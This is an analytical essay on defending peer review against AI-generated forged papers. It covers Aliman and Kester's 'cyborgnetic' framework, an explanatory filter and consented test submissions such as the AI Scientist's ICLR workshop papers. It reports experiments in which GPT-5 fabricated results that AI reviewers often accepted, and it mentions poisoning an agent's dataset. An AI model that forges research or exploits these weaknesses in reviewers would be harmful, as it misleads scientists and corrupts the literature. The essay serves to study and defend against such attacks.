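A research blog post, *epistemology and adversarial attacks* (2022), makes a similar point about machine learning in the natural sciences. Its author objects that the only standard of truth for a machine-learning model is its performance on a finite set of test data, usually drawn from the same source as its training data. People in industry treat a successful adversarial attack as a strange feature of a method, but the author thinks that in science it should invalidate the method completely. If so, one good counterexample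 is enough to reject a method, even if its average score is high.

Aliman and Kester extend this attitude to forgeries. They advise scientists to seek out deepfake texts, at their own pace and in settings they choose, and to practise criticising them. They say that trying to avoid such texts altogether could eventually mean retreating from society.

Testing a paper takes much longer than faking one. If a model can draft a paper every ten minutes, it can produce 240 in the 40 hours that an engineer might spend on one serious test. Automated systems may have to do the first sorting, and attackers can target those too. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee (2025) studied attacks on systems that process reports about cyber threats. The study concentrated on fake text that evades these systems, because evasion lets attackers flood or poison them later.

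The engineer can reduce this work by testing claims instead of papers, since one good test of a method is enough whether ten papers describe it or a thousand. She can also test only the methods she intends to use. This approach works less well against a forger who invents a different claim each time, or in fields such as medicine, where one test may take years and involve thousands of patients.

Bold theories are also easier to attack dishonestly, because the more a theory forbids, the easier it is to fake a counterexample. In computer security, engineers can check a claimed counterexample fairly easily by demanding the attack program and running it themselves. But an ecologist who reads that a protected species has vanished from a remote valley may have to go there to check.

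Even an honest test can mislead the engineer. If her colleague fails to break the method, she learns only that he didn't find a weakness. In the attack that Aliman and Kester feared, the forger praises a method because he already knows its weakness and plans to use it. Her colleague would have to find the same weakness, probably with less time to look.

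## The tools proposed to put the defences into practice

In the 2022 chapter on deliberate misuse, Aliman and Kester combined the three defences with seven ways of using language models to make scientists more creative, and called the framework generic cyborgnetic defence (GCD). A cyborgnet is a working unit that joins Type II entities, which today means people, with Type I entities such as tools, ideas or AI systems. A scientist who uses a language model to criticise a draft forms a cyborgnet with it, as does a forger who uses one to write a fake paper.

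Aliman and Kester's reason for giving the scientist a language model comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Ashby's law of requisite variety states that "only variety can destroy variety". If an attacker has 60 tricks, and no response produces the same outcome against any two of them, a defender with six responses can never reduce the number of possible outcomes below ten. To guarantee one particular outcome, she would need at least 60. They argue that since a language model gives the attacker more variety, the defender may benefit from one too.

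Meeting the law's minimum doesn't guarantee success. The defender's variety also doesn't have to come from a language model, and one good check, such as repeating an experiment, may defeat many tricks at once. But research on peer review gives some support to the pairing. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The overlap in specific criticisms was 3.4% between two human reviewers, 5.1% between a human and an AI, and 20.9% between two AIs. Pairing a human reviewer with an AI therefore adds nearly as much variety as pairing them with a second human, while a panel of AIs has much less.

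Language models can also help people write better reviews. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites a randomised study of 20,000 reviews for ICLR 2025, in which feedback from a language model made human reviewers' reports clearer and easier to act on.

### Seven ways to increase creativity

The seven creativity strategies come from Aliman's earlier work on psychology and neuroscience. In plain words, they are to:

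- use a language model to improve people's ability to criticise;
- use it to prompt many different ideas;
- use it to change how people experience themselves while awake;
- use it to extend the creative work and forgetting that the brain does during sleep;
- encourage people to use it often;
- use it to extend the human senses;
- bring the model closer to human feelings and values.

Aliman and Kester suggest concrete ways to put criticism, varied ideas and frequent use into practice. A scientist can ask a model to solve a problem, look for mistakes in its answer and ask again. They also suggest training one model on papers from one discipline, then training a second, on papers from a different discipline, to write text that the first would be unlikely to predict.

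The other tools are more obscure. To bring a model closer to human values, Aliman and Kester would add moral or aesthetic terms to the quantity it minimises in training, but scientists would still have to choose and measure those terms, which is hard. To loosely imitate sleep, they suggest retraining the model on scrambled and recombined text. A programmer could do this, but the research they cite is about sleeping people and gives little reason to expect the same benefit in a model. They say little about self-experience beyond a sense of empowerment and responsibility, and it is unclear how a model that produces text would extend anyone's senses.

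### Maps, research plans and exercises

Aliman and Kester described their practical tools as "design fictions". They imagined a recent past in which any scientist could use and modify a model like GPT-3, and wrote about what scientists "could have" done with it. They chose a past setting to stress that the tools were already feasible, but they did not test any of them.

One tool is a map of where false text could enter a research project. The team lists its members, datasets, software and sources, and draws how information passes between them. It then looks for weak points as an attacker would. In the data-poisoning experiment by Gyevnár and colleagues, for example, such a map would have marked the step where the AI agent searched the web for a dataset. The map fails if the team overlooks a route, and it gives no protection until someone adds a check at the weak point. Aliman and Kester also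 accept that some attacks may stay hidden until their effects appear.

Aliman and Kester also recommend registered reports, in which researchers submit their question, reasoning and method to a journal before they have results. Reviewers criticise the plan, and if it is good enough, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Aliman and Kester want reviewers to judge mainly how well the proposal explains what it sets out to test. The guarantee of publication removes one motive for fraud, because a researcher who only needs a publication no longer needs an exciting result. It does little against a saboteur, who can submit an excellent plan and then invent the data.

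Aliman and Kester propose a writing exercise for students. The student writes an opening paragraph and then continues the argument, while a language model writes a rival version of each new paragraph. An evaluator who knows only the opening then tries to pick out the student's version of every later paragraph. With five later paragraphs, guessing would succeed one time in 32. The student practises keeping an argument coherent and may get ideas from the model's versions. But the evaluator might succeed just by recognising the student's style, or fail because the model also argues well.

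Scientists could develop the same model into a generator of deepfake science that offers many possible continuations of a text for them to criticise. Reviewers would practise on its output, and any filter for journals would have to block at least that output. Reviewers trained this way might learn the patterns of one generator and miss fakes from another. They would also need to practise on genuine papers, or they could learn to reject everything.

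### Test submissions

Aliman and Kester suggest that scientists test peer review the way companies test the security of their systems. Companies pay testers to break in and report the weaknesses privately, which gives the companies time to fix them before anyone publishes the details. Scientists would agree on how to disclose the results, then submit AI-written papers and record which ones got through. Such tests use up reviewers' time, and a fake that nobody withdraws could end up in the literature.

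The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners have since run a close equivalent. Their system, the AI Scientist, generates research ideas, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the paper. As Lu, Lu and colleagues report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026), they included three of its papers among the 43 that reviewers assessed for a workshop at ICLR 2025. They had permission from the conference, the workshop organisers and a university ethics board, and had agreed to withdraw the papers whatever the outcome. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones.

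One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The other two fell short of acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% for the main conference. If each AI paper had also had a 70% chance, at most one of the three would still have been accepted about 22% of the time, so the test is weak evidence of how these papers compare with human ones. It doesn't give a success rate for the system either, because people chose three of about 40 ideas that the system had produced, had it write several papers on each, and submitted the best, according to *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025).

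The accepted paper tested whether a certain penalty during training would help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and found that it did not. All the reviewers wanted a clearer account of why the penalty should have worked, but they recommended acceptance because they found the negative result informative. Yamada and colleagues later examined the code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between training and testing, which could make the results unreliable. A reviewer who demanded a good explanation might have stopped the paper for lacking one, but not because of the overlap.

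The AI Scientist ran its experiments and nobody meant to mislead science, so these papers were not forgeries. The test still shows that the kind of exercise Aliman and Kester imagined is practical if the organisers consent.

### The explanatory IPS

Aliman and Kester's most ambitious tool is an explanatory intrusion prevention system (IPS), which would block papers that explain nothing before they reach peer review. In computer security, an IPS blocks an attack, while an intrusion detection system raises an alarm about it. A human evaluator, working with a language model, would judge whether each submission offers an explanation. Any that does would go on to peer review, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The evaluator might use a version of the writing exercise, with software to even out differences in style.

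Like the first defence, this filter would let through a forger who invented a plausible mechanism. It might also stop useful work that explains little, such as a careful set of measurements or the AI Scientist's negative result.

Aliman and Kester suggest combining the IPS with a test of whether an entity is Type I. A human evaluator looks for evidence that the entity can create and understand explanations. If it passes, the evaluator concludes that it is not Type I, but a failure is inconclusive because people can fail too. A person may be too young or unwilling to take part, or the evaluator may not have found a subject that suits them.

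This makes the test awkward to use for screening authors. A journal that rejected everyone who failed would exclude honest people, but if it accepted them all, the test would screen out no one. The test also examines the author, although under the second of the three defences, scientists should judge only the content.

The filter's use of a language model raises another difficulty. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write AI research papers with invented results, and had three other OpenAI models review them. They used 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions to set the threshold score for acceptance. When the threshold matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, the models accepted between 32% and 67% of the fakes, depending on how GPT-5 had presented the results. When the threshold was slightly lower, they accepted up to 82%.

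The models often questioned a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. In every version of the experiment, one of them did this for at least half of the papers it had questioned. Jiang and colleagues then told the models to look for fabrication while reviewing a mixture of 50 real and 50 fake papers. The share of papers they flagged rose from 57% to 86%, but the share they accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%.

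This experiment used only AI reviewers, which could not search the literature or run code. They were not asked whether a paper explained its results, so the experiment did not test the IPS directly. But it suggests that an evaluator should be wary of a model's overall verdict.

Results for the AI Scientist's own automated reviewer support the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues found that it was about as accurate overall as human reviewers but made different mistakes. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers in an earlier comparison wrongly accepted 17%. A forger would therefore have a better chance with the automated reviewer, although human reviewers wrongly rejected far more good papers.

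### Too many papers for the evaluators

Aliman and Kester caution that GCD can make science resilient to attack but not immune, and that people "cannot and should not" automate it entirely. The evidence from AI reviewers supports the second caveat, but keeping people involved takes a lot of work when submissions grow quickly.

According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), ICLR's submissions rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025, from 7,262 to 11,603. Its list of reviewers doubled, but the number of area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, rose by only 32%, so reviewers were not the bottleneck that year. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) records a further rise to 19,525 submissions for ICLR 2026, when 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. Submissions for 2027 look set to exceed 60,000, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*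 (2026). The same number of reviewers would then have to write about 13 reviews each for every paper to get as many reviews as in 2026.

A human filter could still save time if it were quick. If an evaluator spent half an hour on each paper, filtering 60,000 papers would take 30,000 hours. If the usual four reviews take 12 hours per paper in total, the filter would recover that time by blocking just over 4% of the papers. Half an hour may be enough to spot a paper that explains nothing, but it is probably too little to find what is wrong with a forged explanation.

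Using a model to choose which papers people read would save little time. When Jiang and colleagues had one model look only for fabrication, it flagged 98% of the fake papers but also 84% of the real ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 submissions were fake, people would still have to check about 847. A newer model might do better.

For preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, Aliman and Kester suggest that a program select a sample of new uploads for the filter. If it picked one in ten at random, a single forged paper would go unchecked 90% of the time. If a forger uploaded ten papers, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was checked, so sampling works better against large numbers of forged papers than against a single well-made fake.

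Conferences have begun to limit submissions instead. ICLR 2027 allows 20 per author and sets further limits for people who have never published at a major venue. That reduces the load by judging authors on their record, which Aliman and Kester wanted science to avoid. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes that one named author of each paper review for the conference, so that the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers. This would fit Aliman and Kester's principles better, but a forger could name an invented author and have a language model write the reviews.

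### Aliman's later work

Aliman has developed these ideas on her own website under the name SriShriNet Institute, which describes its version of Popper's philosophy as a refinement for "the deepfake era". Her 2023 book *Epistemic Security Augmentation* covers epistemic security, by which she means protecting the ways people create knowledge and pass it on, and how to evaluate claims that someone has built an artificial superintelligence. Some of her other work mixes science and philosophy with art, including *Unbound(ed) Epistemic Funambulism*, a framework she describes as conceived "purely for purposes of self-education".

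A later commentary by Aliman and Kester, *Science in the Age of Algorithmic Chrysopoeia?*, also discusses how to evaluate claims of superintelligence (chrysopoeia is the alchemists' word for making gold). They warn that forged evidence that an algorithm has surpassed humanity could mislead scientists who rely on data, which extends their 2021 worry to research on AI itself. They would require anyone making such a claim to compare the algorithm with the whole of human civilisation, and to explain how the algorithm works and why intelligence is algorithmic at all. The algorithm would also have to produce several advances on the scale of a civilisation, such as a usable explanation of how to create a new universe in a laboratory.

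Aliman and Kester now hold that no algorithm can make creative leaps of this kind. This is hard to reconcile with *Moral programming*, where they argued that a Type II AI must be possible, partly because of the universality of computation. It also does little to help a journal's evaluator decide whether an ordinary paper explains its results.
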